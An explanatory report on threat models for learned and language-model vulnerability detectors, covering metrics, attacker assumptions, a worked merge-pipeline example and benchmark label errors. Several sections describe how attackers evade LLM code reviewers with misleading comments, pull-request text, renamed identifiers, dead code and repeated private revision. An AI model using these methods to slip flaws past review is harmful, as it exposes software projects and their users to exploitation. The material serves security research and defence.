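# Threat Models for Learned Vulnerability Detectors

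## What is a learned vulnerability detector?

A learned vulnerability detector is a trained model that reads source code and labels it as vulnerable or benign. The simplest detectors classify a single function as vulnerable or not. The newest are language models that search a whole project, run its code and report what they find. Software teams use detectors to catch security flaws before attackers do, and most of those flaws are honest mistakes. Detection is harder when a programmer wants a flaw to go unnoticed. What the detector reads then matters a great deal, because that programmer wrote much of it.

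### Flaws, records and classes

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make the program do things its owners never meant to allow. In the language C, programmers have to check the limits of an array themselves, and one forgotten check is enough:

```c
void save_score(int scores[10], int i, int value) {
    scores[i] = value;
}
```

The array has ten places, numbered 0 to 9. If `i` comes from a stranger on the network and equals 12, the program writes into memory that belongs to something else. The program may crash or, in a bad case, the stranger can choose what to overwrite and take control of the machine. Adding the line `if (i < 0 || i >= 10) return;` fixes the function.

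Two public catalogues track such flaws. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw its own number, and Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws into types. The toy function is an example of CWE-787, out-of-bounds write. A similar real flaw is CVE-2026-33901, a high-severity flaw in the image software ImageMagick, where the code copied text into a buffer without a bounds check. It is listed on the disclosure dashboard of the AI company Anthropic (2026). *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 40,000 CVE records were published in 2024.

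Detecting vulnerabilities differs from detecting malware. Malware is code meant to do harm, such as a program that copies passwords and sends them away, and a malware detector looks for the harmful behaviour. `save_score` does nothing harmful until someone feeds it a bad number. For this reason, the review by Kaniewski and colleagues excludes malware studies as a separate domain. The distinction is less clear when a programmer omits a bounds check on purpose, because the result looks just like an accidental omission. Such code contains little for a malware detector to find, so a vulnerability detector is needed to catch it.

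### Five kinds of detector

In *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) write the classic detector as ŷ = f(φ(z); θ). Here z is the source code, φ turns it into numbers, f is a model with learned parameters θ, and ŷ is the label, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for not. An attacker who writes the code controls z, and one who tampers with the training data can influence θ. Later designs take far more than one function as input and return far more than a single label, and both changes affect what an attacker can do.

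Early neural detectors treated code as a flat sequence of tokens. Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*, argued that this loses the program's structure, and built a graph neural network that represents each C function as a graph. The nodes come from the syntax tree, which breaks code down into nested statements, expressions and single tokens. Four kinds of edge connect them: the tree's own branches, the order in which statements can run, the path of each variable from one use to the next, and the order of tokens in the source. Over several rounds, the network updates each node with information from its neighbours, and the last layers combine all the nodes into one label for the function. In `save_score`, the graph would link `i` to the array access with no condition in between, which is the sort of pattern such a network can learn.

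Zhou and colleagues spent about 600 hours labelling data from four C projects by hand, and their model reached 74% accuracy on 40 recent CVEs from those projects. Each node also carries a piece of source text, so the names a programmer picks affect the label, as does the structure. Researchers still use this design. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that its network performs almost as well as language models a hundred times its size.

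Fine-tuned code transformers came next. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models, and CodeBERT is a transformer trained on code. Researchers fine-tune it, or train it further, on functions labeled vulnerable or benign. The software splits each function into tokens (words or parts of words), replaces each token with a number, and shortens or pads the list to a fixed length. The output is again a label for the function. LineVul, a well-known detector of this type, also flags suspect lines using the model's attention scores, which measure how strongly each token influences the others.

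*LineVul* and similar models take at most 512 tokens, and code past that limit has no effect on the verdict. *StagedVulBERT* (2024) reports that only 61% of vulnerable programs fit whole within it. The lines a detector marks as suspect may also be wrong. Pintore and colleagues compared the lines that most influenced a prediction with the lines that held the flaw, and found that non-vulnerable lines consistently influenced the models. In one of their samples, CodeBERT gave the right label mainly because of lines 3 and 5, although the flaw was in line 4. This helps an attacker, since harmless lines are easy to change without affecting the flaw.

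A prompted language model needs no special training. The user gives it the code and asks whether it is vulnerable, perhaps adding a description of a weakness, a few solved examples, or results from static analysis (rule-based or logical checking of code without running it). The answer can be a yes or no, a CWE class, or an explanation in prose. Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed 227 studies, including studies of fine-tuned models. Of these, 156 used the yes-or-no task, 90 had the model identify the type of flaw, and 27 tested for one particular type; some did more than one. The model receives the comments in the file along with the code unless someone removes them first, so the code's author can use them to address the model in ordinary language. This doesn't work on a detector that receives only a graph of the code's variables and branches.

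Models that retrieve similar past flaws add a library to the prompt. *Vul-RAG* (2024) introduced a version that works in three steps:

1. Before any scanning, a language model goes through old CVEs and their fixes. For each it records what the code was for, what caused the flaw and how the fix removed it.
2. When a new function arrives, the model summarises its purpose and behaviour, and a search picks out past flaws in code that does similar work.
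3. The model takes these past flaws one at a time and asks whether the new function has the same cause and whether it already contains the fix. It stops as soon as it judges the function vulnerable. If no past flaw leads to that verdict, the function counts as benign.

For `save_score`, a useful entry would describe an unchecked index and give a range check as the remedy. The output is still a label, but the code under review now also influences which past cases the model sees. In *Revisiting Vul-RAG*, Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer (2026) reran the method with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 586 pairs of Linux kernel functions. Each pair held a vulnerable function and its repaired version. At best, a model labeled both functions correctly in about 30% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The newer models, none larger than about 33 billion parameters, did no better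 than the older ones. This is a reason to doubt the label a model gives when it sees only one function, though the result does not carry over to much stronger models with tools.

An agent is a language model that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes an agent that forms a hypothesis about a flaw, searches and reads files, follows data through the program, runs code and tests, and revises the hypothesis. It then reports the type of vulnerability, the places in the code and the path that leads to it. An agent that finds `save_score` can look up every place that calls it. If all of them check `i` first, there may be nothing to report, but a detector that reads only that function can't see those checks.

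Agents have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, a benchmark for reproducing real vulnerabilities in source repositories, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Reproducing a known flaw differs somewhat from declaring unfamiliar code safe, which is the task a hostile author tries to exploit. An agent also takes in more material that such an author may have written: documentation, tests, configuration, and the program's output.

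### Where detectors sit

Programmers first encounter detectors in the editor. Coding agents now flag common vulnerabilities and suggest fixes there (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*). The warning goes to the person who wrote the code, so a hostile author can ignore it.

The merge gate is a more serious obstacle because it can block a code change from joining a project. This automatic check has to run on every change, so small, fast models suit it. Farmer and colleagues built their model for this kind of development pipeline.

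A team can also scan the whole repository periodically, even if no one has just changed it. Anthropic sells a service to companies that does this. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the service traces data across files and reports each finding with a confidence level, a severity and a way to reproduce the problem. It also prepares patches, which a person has to approve.

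Finally, a team may want to check third-party packages before installing them. Most software contains such packages, and the person running the detector may know nothing about who wrote them. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) presents a chain of agents that checks packages from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. The agents look for places where outside input reaches a dangerous operation, then try to confirm each flaw with a working exploit.

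Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October 2026, is a current example of a repository scanner. It is free, and open-source projects have to opt in. Maintainers, the people who run a project, enrol by opening a pull request (a proposed code change with a title and description) on the scanner's own repository. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026), they must supply the address of their code, a contact, and a build file that installs everything the project needs, so that the agent can work without internet access. They can also add a file specifying which code to test and how to classify the findings. If these files are in the project's own repository, outside contributors can also propose changes to them.

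The service emails its reports without anyone at Anthropic checking them first. Each report explains a suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, when available, how to fix it. Later scans look for new flaws and for ones that earlier scans missed. Anthropic says it skips this check because human review had become the bottleneck, with reviewers getting through about 6,000 of the over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities its models had produced in six months. The service is meant for established projects that already keep up with verified reports, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page advises against it for those that do not.

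Skipping review seems defensible on the early evidence. Penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, examined 97 high- or critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. Anthropic concedes that reports can exaggerate severity or misread a project's security assumptions. The results also cover only flaws the scanner flagged, so they don't measure how many it missed.

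### Counting right and wrong answers

A detector is right when it flags a vulnerable sample (a true positive) or passes a benign one (a true negative). It is wrong when it flags a benign sample (a false positive), which wastes someone's time, or passes a vulnerable one (a false negative), which is the error an attacker wants.

Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, of which 200 are vulnerable. A detector flags 150 of the vulnerable functions and 490 of the 9,800 benign ones.

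| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of vulnerable samples that the detector flags | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| False positive rate | share of benign samples that it wrongly flags | 490 / 9,800 = 5% |
| Precision | share of its alarms that are correct | 150 / 640 ≈ 23% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | ≈ 36% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, more than three in four alarms are false because benign functions are so much more common. F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, also depends on the mix of vulnerable and benign functions. *Outside the Comfort Zone* (2024) reports an extreme case in which a version of CodeBERT without fine-tuning labelled everything vulnerable. Its recall was 100%, but it could not distinguish vulnerable code from benign code on either of two datasets. Its F1 was still 67% on the dataset where half the samples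 were vulnerable, compared with 5% on PrimeVul, where fewer than 3% were.

The names of metrics also need care. Anthropic's dashboard gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, meaning that outside security firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by 2 November 2026. In statistics that phrase usually means recall, but Anthropic's figure is precision. The precision is very high, and the confirmed findings include some real bugs that others had already reported or that maintainers may never fix. Recall can't be calculated here because nobody knows how many flaws those projects contain.

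Evasion lowers a detector's recall. The attacker changes the input so that the detector misses a flaw it would otherwise report, which turns a true positive into a false negative. Benchmarks normally give clean recall, which is measured with no attacker present and so cannot show how often evasion would succeed. The success rate depends on the threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, know and can change, and what limits them.

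## What must a realistic threat model specify?

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer et al., 2023) describes an attacker by knowledge, capabilities and goal, as is usual in research on machine-learning security. A threat model for code review must also specify who the attacker is, which code they start from, how many tries they get, what the attack costs compared with other ways in, and what counts as success. Studies that differ on these points still report their results as the attack success rate, the share of correctly flagged vulnerabilities that an attack gets the detector to label benign.

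### Who attacks, and what for

An outside contributor can propose a change to a project but can't merge it. The change is usually short, everyone can read it, and maintainers may review it more closely if they don't know the contributor. An insider can often merge code, may know how the team configured the detector, and may be allowed to dismiss its warnings.

The maintainer of an upstream project, one whose code other projects build on, can include a flaw in a new version among perhaps thousands of other changed lines. The downstream team that receives it may scan only the code it wrote itself. A package publisher controls every file in the package, including the documentation and tests that an agent may read for context.

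*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) uses one attacker profile to cover a developer with a grudge, a compromised upstream dependency, and an attacker who plants comments in libraries that other projects copy into their own code. All three can introduce misleading comments. But a colleague will probably read the developer's change line by line, and perhaps nobody will read the copied library, so a person is much more likely to notice the same comment in the developer's change.

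Most studies of evasion assume that the attacker wants the detector to miss one flaw. Another attacker might want to trigger so many false alarms that the team stops reading the reports or turns the detector off. If the detector is an agent that can run commands or change the repository, controlling it may be worth more to an attacker than changing any verdict. Each goal needs its own measurement. Recall under attack measures missed flaws and the false positive rate measures false alarms, but neither would reveal that an attacker had taken over an agent that still labels code correctly.

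### Where the attack starts and what may change

*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) starts from functions that the detector already flags. This is appropriate for measuring an attack success rate, since a flaw that the detector misses doesn't need to be hidden. It fits less well when the attacker is writing new code and can choose which flaw to introduce.

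Suppose a detector catches 75% of flaws in unmodified code (its clean recall), and an attack hides 40% of the flaws it catches. The detector already misses 25% of flaws and the attack hides another 30% (40% of 75%), so 55% get through in total, assuming the attack never exposes a flaw the detector would have missed. With clean recall *r* and attack success rate *a*, the share that gets through is (1 − *r*) + *ra*. The 40% measures how fragile the detector's correct answers are, but an attacker who can choose any flaw cares about the 55%, and can do better still by learning which flaws the detector tends to miss.

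An attacker can also submit a change that undoes an earlier security fix, bringing back the flaw. This takes little effort because the flaw is already public, and a working exploit may be too. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) and *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) both build their tests this way. Alexopoulos and colleagues leave the project's history in place, so a reviewer can look up the original fix, and they argue that this favours the defender. Melo and colleagues compress the history so that the reviewer can't find the answer just by comparing commits.

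The threat model must also list what the attacker may edit, such as the executable code, names, comments, tests, build files, commit messages, and the title and description of the pull request. Melo and colleagues hold the code fixed and vary only the title and description, which lets them separate the effect of this text from how hard the flaw is to detect. Sun and colleagues instead allow edits only to the source file.

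Many studies only let the attacker make edits that preserve the program's behaviour, and therefore the flaw. But a real attacker can rewrite the feature completely, as long as some exploitable flaw remains.

Attackers can also spread an attack over time. The threat model in *PRWeaver* (2026) splits one attack across several pull requests, each plausible by itself, so a reviewer has to connect changes made at different times to notice anything wrong. *PRWeaver* found no existing benchmark that covered this case. A threat model should therefore specify a time span, or at least whether the attack has to fit in a single change.

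### What the attacker knows, and how often they can try

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights, while one with black-box access sees only its answers. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 79 papers, divides black-box attackers further. Some use a transfer attack, which they prepare on their own surrogate model and apply unchanged to the target. Others query the target and receive a confidence score with each answer, or only a label.

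Yang and colleagues consider the label-only setting more practical because the attacker needs less information, but their table of evasion studies lists thirteen that rely on scores and one that needs only labels. A language-model reviewer fits neither setting well. It often gives no score, but it does provide a written explanation of its verdict, which can point to the line that revealed the flaw.

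Grosse and colleagues checked such assumptions against practice by surveying 271 people who work with AI in industry. Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases and for black-box evasion in 34.6%. About 37% of respondents allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the number that eight of the eleven black-box attacks in their comparison needed. Those attacks would also work where the limit is higher, so the mismatch is smaller than it first appears.

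The survey covered AI systems of all sorts, and a merge gate on a public project is unusually open. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) describes the opposite extreme, detectors that watch a company's network traffic. To test one, an attacker has to send suspicious traffic that may alert someone, and can't read the verdict because it goes to an administrator's console. To experiment at home instead, the attacker would have to learn which product the company uses, buy it, and rebuild something like the company's network. Apruzzese and colleagues think only skilled and highly motivated attackers would manage this.

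In open source, the same preparation can take an afternoon. A project that runs its reviewer through a public workflow file reveals which tool it uses and often the prompt. The attacker in Alexopoulos and colleagues' study works on a private copy of the project and its review process, reads each rejection, and revises the text up to ten times before submitting anything to the real project. An attacker who revises an attempt after seeing the detector's answer or knowing the defence is called adaptive. A single query limit can't describe this attacker, so the threat model needs one number for tries that the defenders can see and another for private ones.

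There is still a case for assuming more knowledge than most attackers have. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the features, the model and its weights. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Apruzzese and colleagues object that unrealistic threat models can lead defenders to work on the wrong problems.

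Both positions seem right for different purposes. A white-box test comes closer to the worst case, which a team needs to know before it relies on the detector alone. But it poorly predicts how often a contributor will get past a hosted model whose weights only the vendor holds. If the detector is an open-weight model, white-box access is the realistic assumption.

### What it costs and what counts as success

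Grosse and colleagues argue that a threat model should include cost, because attackers act only when they expect to gain more than they spend. Costs vary widely between attacks. Sun and colleagues estimate that preparing an attack directly on a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each kind of edit. Alexopoulos and colleagues put each round of revision at under $2 on average, so ten rounds would cost less than about $20. An attacker who uses a real account may also lose it, along with any trust it had earned.

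These figures mean little without a comparison to the effort other routes require, which Sun and colleagues explicitly leave out. With a clean recall of 75%, an attacker who can keep writing unrelated flaws needs four drafts on average to get one past the detector. If drafts are easy to write, evasion is wasted effort. The attacker could instead steal a maintainer's password, or search the library for an existing flaw, which requires no pull request. Language models have made that search much easier.

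A threat model must also specify what counts as a successful attack. Success could mean that the detector answers "benign", that the reviewer recommends merging, that the project merges the change, or that a release goes out with an exploitable flaw. Each of these is harder to achieve than the one before. Sun and colleagues count only a properly formatted answer that labels the code benign, and treat refusals and unreadable answers as failures for the attacker. This is a cautious measure, but it would undercount successes at a merge gate that lets a change through whenever the reviewer fails to answer, because a refusal there has the same effect as an approval.

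Rejecting a vulnerable change may not stop an attack if the reviewer missed the vulnerability. Suppose the reviewer blocks a change for poor error handling but overlooks a missing bounds check. The contributor fixes the error handling and resubmits the change with the flaw still in it. Melo and colleagues therefore record how often a reviewer rejects a change and, separately, how often it does so because of the underlying security problem. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) goes further and requires a blocking verdict to identify the actual vulnerability and support it with evidence from the repository. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets the strictest rule for attackers, counting a success only if the reviewer approves the change and an exploit then works on the approved code.

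### Four constraints on the edited code

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can change any pixel directly. A vulnerability detector, however, converts source code *z* into numbers φ(*z*), and the attacker may know exactly which numbers would produce a benign label without knowing any program that maps to them. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. They studied Android malware, but their definitions cover any attack that must produce a real object, such as a program or a PDF file. The sequence of edits T that turns *z* into T(*z*) must satisfy four constraints.

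*Available transformations*, written 𝒯, are the automated edits that the attacker is able to make, whether by adding, removing or modifying parts. For source code, *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) lists the edits that researchers most often use:

- renaming identifiers
- inserting statements that never run
- replacing statements with equivalent ones
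- reordering unrelated statements
- deleting parts that never run, such as comments

Permissions narrow the list further. A contributor may be allowed to add a file but have no plausible reason to change the build settings.

*Preserved semantics* requires the edited program to behave like the original. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues use a suite of automated tests, Υ. They count the original *z* and the edited version T(*z*) as equivalent if every test τ in the suite gives the same result on both, written ⟦*z*⟧^τ = ⟦T(*z*)⟧^τ.

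For vulnerable code, the test suite needs at least one test that triggers the flaw, or an "attack" may succeed by accidentally fixing it. For example, adding the missing range check to `save_score` doesn't change its behavior for indices 0 to 9, so a suite that tries only those indices would give the same results for the vulnerable and repaired versions.

Even edits that researchers publish as behaviour-preserving need checking. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) found 94 of them across 28 publications. Of the 39 available in the four implementations chosen for its experiments, only 16 were usable. Some of the rest were written for other languages or purposes, and some failed on edge cases. The study recommends that a future shared collection include proofs of correctness. Sun and colleagues check that their edited code parses and, for a smaller set, that it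 compiles, but they do not claim to prove that it behaves identically.

*Plausibility*, Π, is a set of tests, usually manual, of whether the result looks like a genuine example of its kind. A pull request passes if a maintainer believes someone wrote the code for the stated purpose. Human readers are expensive, so *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* used cross entropy, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, and found that its edits did not make the code less natural. This is useful evidence about style, but it can't show whether a reader would ask why the code contains an ordinary-looking branch that never runs.

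*Robustness to preprocessing* concerns the steps Λ that may alter the code before the model reads it, such as removing dead code. Pierazzi and colleagues require A(T(*z*)) = T(*z*) for every step A in Λ, so no step may change the edited code. This is stricter than necessary for source code, because a formatter that moves one space breaks the equality even if the attack works as well as before. It makes more sense to require that the model's verdict on the edited code stay the same after preprocessing. Of the four kinds of edit in Sun and colleagues' study, a thorough cleaning step could remove three (comments, inactive preprocessor code and branches that never run), but it would leave the fourth, renamed identifiers.

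### The problem in symbols

Write D(*z*) for the detector's label, with 1 for vulnerable and 0 for benign, and let E(*z*) = 1 mean that the flaw in *z* is exploitable. Starting from vulnerable code *z* with D(*z*) = 1, the attacker looks for a T in 𝒯 that meets all of these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D(T(*z*)) = 0 | the detector calls the edited code benign |
| E(T(*z*)) = 1 | the flaw stays exploitable |
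| τ(T(*z*)) = pass, for all τ in Υ | the project's tests pass |
| π(T(*z*)) = 1, for all π in Π | a reader finds the code plausible |
| D(A(T(*z*))) = 0, for all A in Λ | the benign verdict survives preprocessing |
| *q* ≤ Q | the search uses at most Q queries |

Pierazzi and colleagues set no separate condition for the exploit, since their tests can include one, and no query limit, since their attacker knows the whole model. They define the task as minimising a score that drops below zero once the classifier chooses the attacker's target label. An attacker who can see this score can tell whether an edit helped even when the label stays the same. If the attacker sees only labels, they have much less information, and a small query limit Q becomes a serious obstacle.

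Edits also have side effects. To add one function call, an attacker may have to import a library and supply valid arguments, which changes other features the detector uses. These changes can push the verdict either way, and the attacker usually can't compute them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no permitted change to a program's numeric features would flip the detector's label, no permitted edit to the program will flip it either. They also prove that the converse holds only when the attacker can produce every permitted feature change, as with the pixels of an image. Programs rarely allow that, so an experiment that changes the features directly, without producing a program, can overstate the danger.

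The table leaves out the fact that language models can give different answers to the same question, so D(T(*z*)) = 0 may hold on one run and fail on the next. Alexopoulos and colleagues handle this by reviewing each approved pull request five more times. A defender would like to know how often approval happens, even though an attacker may need it only once.

### One contributor, five checks

In a hypothetical C library that keeps scores for online games, a pull request must get past a compiler, a test suite, a static analyser, a language-model reviewer and one maintainer before it reaches the next release.

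The attacker is an outside contributor who has had two earlier fixes merged by the maintainer. They want the reviewer to miss a single flaw, and they start from new code for a feature that contains `save_score` without its range check. They may edit anything in the new files, add tests for the feature, and write the title and description. They can't change the build settings or the reviewer's instructions. They know from the public configuration which reviewer the project uses and what its prompt is, but they can't access its weights.

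The attacker can make perhaps three public attempts before the maintainer loses patience, plus as many private runs as they will pay for. The reviewer has already flagged the first draft in a private run. The work would take a few days and they might lose the account, and they could spend those days looking for an existing flaw in the library instead. They succeed if a published release lets a stranger write outside the array.

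The compiler accepts the change because C permits the unchecked write. The existing tests pass as long as they use indices 0 to 9. A test that used index 12 with a memory checker on would probably stop the attack. The static analyser might catch the flaw if it can follow `i` from the network to the array, but it might lose track of `i` in code it can't analyse. The reviewer and the maintainer both read the change, and either can ask what limits `i`.

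Now suppose the contributor's edits give a 0.9 chance of passing the language model. Static analysis passes the change with probability 0.5 and the maintainer with probability 0.3. For simplicity, let the compiler and tests always pass it. If the checks are independent, the chance of getting through is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135.

An attack that evades the model 90% of the time gets into the library less than one time in seven. A study of the model alone would report the 90%, which a reader could easily mistake for the risk to the project.

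Independence is a convenient assumption and probably a wrong one. Some flaws are hard for everybody. Imagine that half of the contributor's possible changes are subtle and half are plain, with these chances of passing:

| | Model | Static analysis | Maintainer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle change | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.495 |
| Plain change | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | about 0.25 |

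Each check has the same average as before, but the chance of passing all three has almost doubled. A contributor who knows which changes are subtle would submit only those and pass all three checks about half the time. Given only the three averages, the overall chance of passing all three could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3.

The checks can also affect each other. A maintainer who sees the reviewer's approval may read less carefully. If that raises the maintainer's figure to 0.6, the product becomes 0.27. Edits that confuse a model may also look strange to a person, and with a figure of 0.1 for the maintainer, the product falls to 0.045. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of passing the model by the chance of passing static analysis *given* that the model approved, and then by the chance of passing the maintainer given both approvals. Measuring those conditional chances requires a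 test of the whole pipeline.

The attacker can also prepare. If the project uses a free static analyser, the attacker can run it beforehand and submit only code that passes, which removes the factor of 0.5 and brings the product back up to 0.27. Repeated attempts would help even more if they were independent, since five attempts at 0.135 each would give about a 52% chance of at least one success. But they are not independent, because a maintainer who has just rejected two suspicious changes will be more suspicious of the third.

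### How far published threat models differ

Three 2026 studies, by Sun and colleagues, Thornton, and Alexopoulos and colleagues, test whether someone can get vulnerable code past a language model. Thornton found no significant effect from misleading comments, while the other two teams report attacks that often worked. This difference may reflect what each attacker could do, and not only how robust the models are.

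Thornton's attacker writes the comments once, without seeing a verdict, whereas the attacker in Alexopoulos and colleagues' main experiment keeps revising and can rewrite the whole description of the change. Thornton measures success by a significant rise in missed flaws, averaged over many samples. Alexopoulos and colleagues' attacker has one flaw to hide and needs only one approval. Sun and colleagues' attacker can alter names and insert inactive code, both of which Thornton rules out, but faces no human reader.

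None of the three studies measures the chance that a flaw passes every check in a real project. Alexopoulos and colleagues come closest to a real setting by using actual projects and their review tools, but they state that the AI reviewer is one of several checks where people, tests and static analysis are also in place.

| Assumption | Sun and colleagues | Thornton | Alexopoulos and colleagues |
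|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who controls code that an automated scanner flags | Insider or compromised contributor | Someone who submits a pull request to a project with an AI reviewer |
| Starting point | C and C++ functions that the detector already flags | 100 samples written for the study, each with one known flaw | 33 known flaws, brought back by undoing their fixes in 20 real projects |
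| Permitted changes | Names, comments, inactive preprocessor code, branches that never run | Comments only | Description, commit message and comments |
| Knowledge | Ranges from full access to the weights to a surrogate only | That a language model reviews the code, but not which model, prompt or defence | The project's review process, with a private copy for testing |
| Revision | Optimises on an accessible model; no revision against the target in a transfer attack | None | Up to ten refinements after the first draft |
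| Other checks | No human review or static analysis | Comments must survive basic human review; no static analysis | Acknowledges other checks but attacks only the AI reviewer |
| Cost | Gives computing time; leaves out other routes | Not part of the threat model | Under $2 per refinement on average |
| Success | A valid answer that labels the code benign | A statistically significant rise in missed flaws | A recommendation to merge with no more than minor concerns |

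## What does benchmark accuracy leave out?

An attack success rate covers only the flaws that a detector catches in unmodified code. Benchmarks often overstate how many it catches, even with no attacker present, because of wrong labels, repeated code, missing context and an unrealistic share of vulnerable samples. A benchmark score is also an average over samples that nobody chose for their difficulty, whereas an attacker can choose a flaw that is hard to detect.

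### Wrong labels and repeated code

Most large datasets take their labels from security fixes. Researchers find a commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed a known vulnerability. They label the old version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable, and the new versions and unchanged functions as benign. This takes little effort, but a fix often changes functions that were not vulnerable.

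In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) checked 50 functions marked as vulnerable in Devign, a dataset hand-labelled by Zhou and colleagues. Only 24% were vulnerable. For BigVul, the dataset used for LineVul, they cite an earlier estimate of 25%.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, tested vulnerability labels by running the code. For each of the 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets, an AI agent, Claude Opus 5, was set to reconstruct the old code, try to trigger the flaw, and run the same input on the repaired version. In BigVul, the agent confirmed a defect in 40% of these functions, rejected the label for 43%, and left the rest unresolved. One fix to the compression library zstd shows how the errors arise. It changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable, but only one had lacked a buffer size check. The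 fix only added debugging messages to the other three.

The 40% is higher than the earlier 25%, perhaps because Zhang and Chen count any real defect in the function, even one unrelated to the listed CVE. They then rescored LineVul against the corrected labels without retraining it. Its precision on BigVul fell from 91% to 47%, while its recall barely changed. Much of its apparent precision had come from agreeing with wrong labels. However, the corrected test set also omits unresolved functions and duplicates, which may explain part of the drop.

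Duplicates between the training and test sets matter because a model can memorize functions from its training data. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in the BigVul dataset, and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes, had exact copies in the training data. Random splits cause a related problem, since a model may be trained on the repaired version of a function and then tested on the older, vulnerable version.

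### PrimeVul and its paired functions

Ding and colleagues built the dataset PrimeVul to remove these faults. They labeled a function vulnerable if it was the only one that a security fix changed, or if the CVE description named either the function or its file and, in the latter case, the fix changed no other function in that file. They removed duplicates and split the data by date, with the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions. Zhang and Chen confirmed 92% of the vulnerable labels.

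StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.26% when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on BigVul. The same trained model had an F1 of 3.09% on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised this only to 18.05%, so unfamiliar data explains just part of the drop. PrimeVul also has a smaller share of vulnerable functions, which by itself lowers F1. Accuracy, however, rose from 96.2% to 97.1%, because nearly all the functions were benign and the model classified nearly all of them that way.

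Ding and colleagues proposed a score that is harder to misread. The detectors they trained give each function a number and flag it if the number exceeds a threshold. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the false positive rate is at most 0.5%, then reports the false negative rate, the share of vulnerable functions the detector misses:

VD-S = false negative rate, given a false positive rate ≤ 0.5%

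The Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S) is the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when it is allowed at most 50 false alarms per 10,000 benign functions, so lower is better. CodeBERT had an F1 of 63% on BigVul, but its VD-S there was 82%. The models trained and tested on PrimeVul scored 89% to 92%. A prompted language model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so VD-S doesn't apply to it directly.

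PrimeVul also contains 5,480 pairs, each with a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text. For the toy function `save_score`, the pair would be the original and the version with the range check. A detector that has only learned what risky code tends to look like will give both the same label.

| Result on PrimeVul's test pairs | StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | GPT-4, reasoning step by step | Random guessing |
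|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | 2.3% | 12.9% | 22.7% |
| Both called vulnerable | 8.2% | 54.3% | 26.2% |
| Both called benign | 88.3% | 24.5% | 26.4% |
| Labels reversed | 1.2% | 8.3% | 24.7% |

Random guessing gets more pairs right than GPT-4 did, but it also reverses far more of them, so the top row alone makes GPT-4 look worse than it was.

### The share of vulnerable code

Even with perfect labels, a benchmark can mislead if it contains too many vulnerable functions. Suppose 100 of a project's 10,000 functions are vulnerable, and a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It flags 90 of the vulnerable functions and 495 of the 9,900 benign ones, so its precision is 90/585, or about 15%. Its accuracy is about 95%, below the 99% a program would get by always answering "benign".

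The same detector would look excellent on a balanced benchmark:

| Share of functions that are vulnerable | Precision at 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 1% | 15% |
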